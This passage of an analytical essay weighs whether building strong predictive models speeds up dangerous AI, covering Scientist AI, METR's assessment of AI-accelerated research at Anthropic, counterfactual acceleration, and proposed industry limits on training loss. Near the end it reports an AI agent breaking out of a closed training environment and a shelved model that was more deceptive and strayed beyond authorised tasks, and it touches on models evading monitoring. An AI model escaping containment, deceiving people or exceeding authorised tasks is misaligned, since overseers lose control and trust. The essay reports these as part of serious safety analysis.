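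Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 that competition would push developers from tools towards agents. His argument is partly economic, since a tool has to wait for a slow and expensive person to act on its output. A trading firm whose software needs approval for every trade will lose to one whose software trades directly, even if both make equally good forecasts.

Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, and so better even at the tasks people would give to a tool. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation to spend more time on, while a passive predictor has to learn from whatever it receives. Reasoning models fit this expectation well. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers also teaches it which intermediate steps are worth writing down, and each step is a choice about what to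 compute next. OpenAI's o3 gained its lead over GPT-4o mostly in this way, with almost no change in loss.

This argument is about what developers will build if nothing restrains them. A law that makes companies liable for their software's mistakes could make human approval worth the delay, and some customers will prefer human approval even without such a law. But if a strong predictor is widely available, the argument against building predictors requires only that a few developers turn it into an agent by removing human approval.

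### Scientist AI

The most developed opposing case comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a predictor that they designed to have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would not commit itself to one theory but average over all of them, giving more weight to those that the data support:

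P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, but one implies a 1 per cent chance of serious harm and the other a 41 per cent chance. Scientist AI should average the two and estimate 21 per cent, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would estimate 1 per cent. One of the main uses Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. If the limit were 5 per cent, the software would block the drug using Scientist AI's estimate but allow it using the other system's.

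A language model learns to continue a document as its writer would, even if the writer wants to deceive or persuade. Scientist AI would instead treat the document as an observation to be explained. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the observation is only that the builder wrote this. The builder might have written it because the bridge is safe, or because they wanted to be paid.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this approach. In January 2026 he told Fortune that its work had made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He was judging his own project, and even if he is right, the claim addresses only part of the objection, because someone could still use such a system as an excellent component for pursuing their own goals.

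In the ticket example, Scientist AI could do the forecasting in step 2. Because its forecasts account for uncertainty, it would overrate fewer bad plans than an overconfident predictor, which would make the resulting agent more effective. A user with a more harmful goal than ticket revenue would get the same benefit. Scientist AI could also help with science by ranking experiments by how much information they are expected to yield. If nobody reviews the ranking and a laboratory robot runs the top experiment each time, the result is the same four-step loop, with information as the score.

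A company could make misuse harder by keeping the model's weights secret, answering questions only through an online service, and using the guardrail to refuse requests for dangerous plans. But a loop can break a plan into thousands of forecasts that each look harmless. The protection also ends if somebody steals the weights.

I think the strongest reply available to LawZero's supporters is that anyone who wants an agent in 2026 can already buy one. Converting Scientist AI into an agent would be worth the trouble only if it predicted considerably better than the models inside existing agents. Otherwise, it would add little to the danger. But a guardrail has to foresee the consequences of a powerful agent's actions, which probably takes ability comparable to the agent's in at least some fields. Making Scientist AI more useful as a guardrail would therefore also make it more tempting to convert.

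### AI systems at work on AI research

A predictor can also shorten timelines without becoming an independent agent, because people can use it to improve the next generation of AI. Companies now do this with pretrained predictors that have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. These systems write code, run experiments and analyse the results, usually with human researchers directing them.

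AI systems have quickly become better at the routine parts of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI systems in 2024 could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in a test called CORE-Bench, given each paper's code and data. Fifteen months later, they scored close to the maximum. Anthropic treats reproducing results as a prerequisite for original research, though it is much easier than deciding what to investigate.

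Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, finds that if each line of this code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with him. His result depends mostly on that assumption, and code that an AI writes in bulk may be longer than it needs to be.

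### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this route is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after an investigation of more than eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

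Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence for this comes from AECI, the composite capability score that Kaplan also used in his reply to Pachocki. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

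That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models.

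Internal models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody looking only at released models could explain the record as a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The later, unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

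METR then estimated how much of the faster progress was due to AI. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's pace rose then because it had adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. They guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

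Most of this was help for human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The "twice" figure also applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Ajeya Cotra notes in a separate essay that the reasons for the 80 per cent estimate are also missing. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

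Readers can therefore check the case that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, but they largely have to trust METR about why. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

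Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. If that was the reason, the company believes that knowledge of how it uses AI in research could speed up its rivals. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to be careful about what it published. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down during the same investigation.

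### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's earlier figures were somewhat lower. In its public risk report for August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

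In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausibly following by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated as steadily as the earlier ones. METR's finding about the most important parts of training gives some reason to doubt this.

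The largest figure came from informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the figures of 12 and 2 could both be roughly true. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

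Cotra treats progress as coming from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithmic progress must triple to three. The factor would be smaller if algorithms contributed more to begin with, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate of the labour needed from four to nine times as much to about ten times.

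The result is close to the 12 from the polls, but that is weak confirmation because Cotra's last step is a rough guess and the answer depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for experiments. The calculation is more useful as a warning about the bottleneck in chips. An AI that makes every researcher ten times faster may only double the pace at which the company's models improve, because it does not give the company more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic withheld.

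### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

The measurements so far concern capability as a whole, but Pachocki has warned that AI may soon speed up pretraining in particular. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. "Similar" apparently refers to the run of mathematical results that followed OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76. Pretraining research resembles mathematics in some ways, since researchers can check whether a new method lowers the loss on held-out data and reward an AI when it does. But testing each idea requires a training run, which checking a proof does not, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

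If he is right, a better predictor will give reinforcement learning more capability to build on, and the resulting agent will help find ways to train a still better predictor. Overfeed.news also reports OpenAI's finding that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A model therefore can't lower its loss just by reasoning for longer before it predicts, and the improvement would have to come from discoveries about training.

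Pachocki used the weak word "conceivable," and he was arguing for shared limits, which a forecast of rapid progress supports. But he can see OpenAI's unreleased models and research, so his forecast is worth taking seriously as a possibility, though he did not give a probability.

### How much is due to prediction itself

An agent built from a predictor gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict, but it learns to act reliably mostly through later training. AutoGPT ran a predictor that was strong for its time in a working loop, yet it was still a poor agent. DeepSeek's result suggests that the missing training can be cheap, but the leading companies now do far more of it. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pretraining. A small group with a copy of a frontier predictor could probably turn it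 into a useful agent, but would struggle to match the best commercial ones.

Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much of AI systems' improvement at AI research comes from pretraining and how much from later training, and METR gives no separate figures for the two. Ivanov's study of open-weight models provides a rough guide. About half of those models' progress continued when the quality of the underlying predictor stayed the same. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. By the same reasoning, the companies could keep improving their AI systems that do research for some time without a better predictor.

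The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore evidence about predictors that have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and not all of it should be attributed to prediction. A pure predictor that its owner never trained further, and never let others train, would probably speed up AI research much less. Few owners are likely to show that restraint. The leading companies already have the software, training tasks and customers for agents, and they turn each new predictor they build into an agent, so for them the second premise nearly describes normal practice. If a safety organisation builds a strong predictor, the truth of the premise depends on whether the organisation can keep the weights secure and resist turning the model into an agent itself.

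## Would others build the same models anyway?

People who say that others will build strong predictors anyway may be making any of three claims:

- Existence: somebody else will build a comparable model sooner or later.
- Timing: somebody else will build it at about the same time.
- Manner: somebody else will build it in much the same way, with similar care, secrecy and uses.

Only the timing claim contradicts premise 3. The manner claim is irrelevant to the speed-up, but it matters a great deal to people who train frontier models because they hope to do it more safely than their rivals.

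### Calculating the speed-up

Counterfactual acceleration is the difference between two dates:

counterfactual acceleration = T(without) − T(with)

T(with) is the date when the world first reaches some capability if a particular group does its work. T(without) is the date when the world would have reached it if the group had done something else and everyone had adjusted. Nobody can observe T(without), so every estimate of how much the group sped up progress is partly a guess about what others would have done.

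Suppose a developer called North finishes a powerful predictor in March 2027, and its only serious rival is a company called South. Here are three guesses about what South would have done without North:

| Without North | South finishes | Acceleration due to North |
|---|---|---|
| South carries on with a project it has already started | April 2027 | 1 month |
| South has no such project and starts one late | November 2027 | 8 months |
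| South hires North's researchers and rents its chips | May 2027 | 2 months |

In all three cases, North's staff can truthfully say that the model would have existed by the end of 2027 anyway, but in one case their work made it arrive eight months earlier.

If one company doesn't build a model, its rivals can use the researchers and chips it would have used, so building the model speeds up AI by less than it would if those resources sat idle. But a rival with no one to catch up with may spend less, which would make the effect of building the model larger.

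A critic of the plan to use predictors for safety research imagined a future model that could already speed up that research tenfold if people drew out everything it could do. Developers who limited themselves to careful conditioning might have to wait for a much smarter and more dangerous model to get the same help. Hudson agreed that bigger models are much riskier, but replied that he expected we would get them anyway.

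Hudson studies the problems that strong predictors will bring, so his research is worth doing if such predictors arrive at all. A group that trains a bigger predictor itself could not justify its work the same way unless others would have built one about as soon.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-documented argument about whether a piece of research sped up AI beyond what would have happened anyway concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed the method with colleagues there and at DeepMind in 2017. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made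 in less than an hour.

Christiano wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also made predictors much more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF that had 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At the end of that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Some safety researchers concluded that their field had helped start an AI race.

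Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that RLHF had so far added little to the commercial value of language models, because developers could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good answers. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but argued that the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He also thought safety researchers should expect to add little to capabilities by accident, since they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

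Ouyang's results partly support him, because RLHF had a substitute, though a somewhat worse one. Training on imitation alone also improved GPT-3 considerably, but people preferred the RLHF models.

ChatGPT's success is harder to explain. Christiano thought it succeeded mainly because anyone could use it and talk to it directly, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. Other companies had similar systems. Google had shown its chatbot LaMDA in 2021, DeepMind described one called Sparrow in September 2022, and Anthropic has said that it had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. So another chatbot would probably have appeared, but companies can have a system for months without releasing it. If the public launch set off the rush of investment, T(without) depends on when another company would have decided to release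 its chatbot.

The rival systems are also weak evidence that others would have developed RLHF anyway. DeepMind researchers helped write the 2017 paper, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without the original research, Sparrow and Claude might not have used the method in 2022.

### Whether good ideas lie unused

Soon afterwards, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a reply objecting that Christiano was treating research like an efficient market, in which somebody quickly takes up every good opportunity. Markets get close to this only when many well-informed people compete hard. Few people worked at the leading edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to one researcher might therefore have gone untried for years.

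Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the technique a few years before most researchers did. Once it was public, laboratories trained models to reason this way, which made them more capable. Conjecture believed that the delay had slowed progress drastically and that publicizing the technique earlier would have done harm.

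Christiano disputed the history. He thought the trick spread when models became capable enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, a very large model that Google announced in 2022. He wrote that researchers inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it was what anyone would try on a mathematics problem. He thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He also asked which products had benefited from training on chains of thought, and pointed out that ChatGPT had not.

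The published experiments mostly support Christiano's view. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in January 2022 that writing out the reasoning steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more, and that smaller ones produced fluent but illogical reasoning. GPT-3 had reached that size in 2020, so the technique might have been useful for about a year and a half before Wei's report. However, Wei's team tested a version of GPT-3 that had been trained further, so the original may have gained less.

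Later events support both sides. Conjecture was right that training models to reason in steps would make them much more capable, as o1 and o3 showed. But OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, more than two and a half years after Wei's paper. Researchers knew throughout that time that reasoning in steps helped, yet nobody had released a model like o1. Something else was holding reasoning models back, perhaps the weakness of the underlying predictors or the difficulty of the reinforcement learning. If so, wider knowledge of the prompting trick in 2020 would probably not have made them arrive much sooner.

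### Whether an early push grows

Conjecture also argued that small steps matter more when they come early, because progress is roughly exponential for a while, and raising an exponential curve slightly at the start raises it a lot later on. Whether this shortens timelines depends on what kind of push it is. Suppose capability doubles every d years and a discovery multiplies it by k, once. The date when capability crosses any fixed threshold then moves forward by

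shift = d × log₂ k

If capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 10 per cent to it, each later level of capability arrives about 0.14 years, or 50 days, earlier. The shift is the same whether the discovery comes in 2023 or 2027. The danger depends on when capability reaches a given level, even though the absolute gap between capability with and without the discovery keeps growing.

A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind made this point in the same discussion. He added that the "small increase" in Conjecture's illustrative graph equaled a third or a half of the remaining progress before catastrophe. To have that effect, a safety researcher might have to match GPT-3 with the computing power used to train GPT-2.

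The formula fails if the discovery also speeds up later progress. An impressive product can attract investment, and better AI can help with AI research, and either would shorten d. Christiano accepted that any effect the chain-of-thought delay had on timelines would have come through investment. Even then, building chip factories and training new researchers still take time, so making AI look a year more advanced now should bring the final date forward by less than a year.

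### When everybody's contribution is small

Conjecture's other objection was that if every safety researcher reasons as Christiano did, each may speed AI up only a little, but the effects accumulate. If 200 researchers each bring a dangerous capability forward by one day, and the effects add, it arrives 200 days sooner.

This version of the objection leaves out the benefits of the researchers' safety work, which also add up. If each researcher's work does more good than harm, so does the total, unless the harms grow faster than the benefits as more people join. Christiano replied to Conjecture that the critics should write down the quantities and compare them.

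But individual effects don't always add up to the joint effect. For example, North and South might independently finish the same model in March 2027, while a third company, West, would have finished it in November. Without North, South would still have delivered the model in March, so North's work didn't speed up its arrival. By the same reasoning, neither did South's. Yet together, the two companies brought the model forward by eight months.

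Zero is the right figure for a decision that only North faces, but not if the same argument persuades both companies to go ahead, or if they could agree to wait. "They would be built anyway" could persuade several companies in this way, since every leading developer can say it about the others.

Christiano's defence was partly that safety researchers were few and weren't trying to push capabilities. He thought the case against safety-minded people working directly on capabilities was more plausible, though still overstated. That distinction matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic as founded to reduce the overall risk from AI, and it now trains some of the world's strongest models. Christiano's reason for expecting safety researchers to have little effect on timelines therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic.

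### How far behind the followers are

Recent competition makes the timing claim look strong. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the lag depends on the skill.

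Followers used to be much further behind. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3, two years later. The comparison is rough because Meta aimed to match one model rather than a set of test scores, but a fall from two years to three months is large. A developer that stopped today would leave a much shorter gap than one that stopped in 2020.

The three-month lag can understate how much the leaders speed up progress, because their success can help followers finish sooner. In the earlier example, South would have finished in November if left alone. If North's success in March convinced South's investors, and South copied what it could, South might finish in June. The lag would then be three months, but North's work would have brought the model forward by eight.

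Developers who are behind can copy the leader by reading papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' outputs, or learning from an announcement that a method works. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to build it, but published a graph showing that results improved with more reinforcement learning. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method. OpenAI then told the *Financial Times* it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Nobody can tell from those four months how long DeepSeek would have needed if o1 had never existed.

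Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment and Pachocki's hesitation about publishing OpenAI's losses both suggest that the companies take copying seriously.

The lag between open-weight models and the leader can also exaggerate how much the leader speeds up AI. If another closed company is working independently and is two weeks behind, the leader speeds up AI by two weeks, however far behind the open-weight models are. Raschka also compared models that the public can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so his figure understates how far the open models are behind the strongest ones.

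Plans that rivals made before they saw the leader's result would be better evidence than the lag. If South had booked its chips and started its training run before North announced anything, South's finishing date would help us estimate what would have happened without North. Large training runs take months to prepare, and companies order chips and power long before that. The timing claim is therefore more believable for the next model than for the one after it, which rivals will design after seeing the next model's results.

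A small safety organisation is in a different position from North. If it trains a predictor that is well behind the frontier, uses known methods and keeps the results private, it hardly speeds up AI, because stronger predictors are already on sale. It could still speed up AI if it found a better way to train predictors and let others learn of it.

### Building them differently

Amodei defends Anthropic without relying on the timing claim. He writes that many groups can build powerful AI, and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it. Anthropic therefore tries to start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

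He accepts the existence claim but denies the manner claim. He writes that Anthropic is better able to get others to follow it when it is in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks the company's record justifies the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's attempt to reach superintelligence leads others to race towards it too. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so he sees better practices at rival companies as a poor trade for a faster race. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still improve its rivals' practices, though less powerfully. That would give some of the benefit while speeding up the race less.

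If Mowshowitz is right about the rivals, they would have moved more slowly with less to catch up to, so their present pace is a poor guide to T(without). Two of OpenAI's leaders, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, agree about the general mechanism. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition "drives progress" and count this among its advantages.

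### Proposals to slow down together

Every estimate so far takes the rivals' plans as given, which a company must do if it is deciding alone but not if it can make an agreement with the others. If North and South both agree to wait, West's date becomes the relevant one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the broader point that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies began saying they wanted such an agreement.

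In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and in November he repeated that a halt would be infeasible and undesirable. So he still thinks that others would build powerful AI if Anthropic gave up, but he treats when that happens as something people can change.

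Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everybody to slow down. A limit on progress would suit a company in that position. This is a reason to want somebody else to set the limit, though it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a bad idea.

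Pachocki's proposal of November 22 was more specific about what to measure. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss had been falling faster since February. Pachocki expected the usual methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. Each of his common limits would hold until developers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

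Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared because otherwise cautious companies would fall behind, which uses the timing claim to support an agreement rather than to excuse going ahead.

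### What a limit on loss would do

A limit on loss would apply directly to the quality of the predictor, which is what this argument is about. The Don't Worry About the Vase post on the proposal quotes a METR employee who is unsure that loss is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips alone would not restrict.

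The limit would need a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set for all the companies.

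The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes more serious difficulties raised in Kaplan's December 4 reply. For instance, a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, and companies could game the measure with almost no downside to themselves.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that give rewards, and has evidence that faulty environments were one cause of some recent incidents.

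This objection should worry anyone who favours predictive models, because a limit on loss restricts the part of training they trust more and leaves the other part unrestricted. Such a limit could delay dangerous AI but make it worse when it arrives.

Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit would be incomplete but still support it. They expect a working standard to make it easier to add limits on later training, and they think this probably outweighs the risk that companies will adopt the loss limit and feel they have done enough. They would also want technical auditors to read a company's training methods and data, and to try to draw out any ability the company has hidden. Even honest auditors might find it hard to say what counts as cheating. For example, a company could have a good reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

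Kaplan presents his objections as problems that a full system of limits would have to solve, and he offers to work on shared measures. Besides loss, he wants developers to track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what Amodei most wants to control.

### What the companies have done so far

According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had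 trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

Anthropic has let outside evaluators in and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

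| Measure | Who | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common limits based on loss | Pachocki | Proposed, without a level or start date |
| Limits on AI's ability relative to people | Altman and Brockman | Proposed, without a level, checker or penalty |
| US law on testing, evaluators and the pace of AI | Amodei | Early outline |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Begun, voluntary |
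| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | Adopted, voluntary |
| Six-week delay to the next pretraining run | Anthropic | Announced, voluntary |
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | Carried out in September, voluntary |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Shelved, voluntary |

None of these measures legally binds a company. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable their models may be. Amodei's outline would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies would also have legal difficulty arranging some of the coordination he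 wants on their own, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The delays are short compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The 14-day wait delays progress the least, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model makes researchers 20 per cent faster than the old one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take 14 ÷ 1.2, or about 11.7 days, with the new one. Each wait therefore delays progress by a little over two days. The delay would be longer if a new model were a much bigger improvement, which is when Amodei would most want it.

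Anthropic's six-week delay may not delay the whole field by six weeks. If a rival would reach the same level two weeks after Anthropic's original date, the world gets the capability only two weeks later. Likewise, training a model first speeds up the field only by the time a rival would have taken to catch up. So a company can't consistently claim that its pauses slow AI down but its training runs don't speed it up.

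Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably delayed powerful AI by less than the headline suggests. Withholding a release doesn't necessarily stop the research, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The episode is better evidence about how companies release AI. OpenAI gave up a planned release amid intense competition because the model had failed its safety tests, so competition doesn't force every company to release whatever it can build.

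### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement among the leading companies to stop developing more powerful models would last only until a developer outside it caught up. Suppose they all stopped at today's level and the best outside developer was three months behind. If that developer kept its present pace, it would pass today's level after three months, and the agreement would have delayed AI by three months.

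If the developer depends on copying, the delay is much longer. Suppose it works at half speed once it has nobody to follow. It then needs six months to make up its three-month lag and reach today's level. Over the next twelve months it gets six months past that level. Without the agreement, the leaders would by then have been eighteen months past it, so the agreement has delayed AI by a year. A three-month lag is consistent with both cases. The delays differ only because of how much followers depend on leaders, which nobody has measured.

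The answer also depends on chips, since the best open-weight developer is Chinese and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Larsen and colleagues point out that an outsider could catch up sooner by stealing training methods that the leading companies had discovered but left unused during a pause. An agreement would therefore also need good security. So far, the American and Chinese governments have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

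## Does earlier arrival raise existential risk?

If a piece of work brings dangerous AI forward by a year, the simplest reason to expect more existential risk is that people have a year less to prepare. Researchers have less time to learn how to control such a system, governments have less time to pass and enforce laws, and the public has less time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Conjecture took this view in 2023 in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, its reply to Christiano. It argued that anyone who thinks AGI has more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe should see speeding up public progress towards it as "obviously bad".

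The harm from losing a year of preparation depends on which year is lost. Researchers may learn little about dangerous models from early ones, which may be too weak, but later models may closely resemble the dangerous ones. A discovery that shortens the later period therefore removes a year of the most useful safety research, which is a greater loss than an early year. Lawmaking depends more on elections and parliamentary timetables than on how capable models are, so it may lose a year in either case.

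### Research that more people cannot speed up

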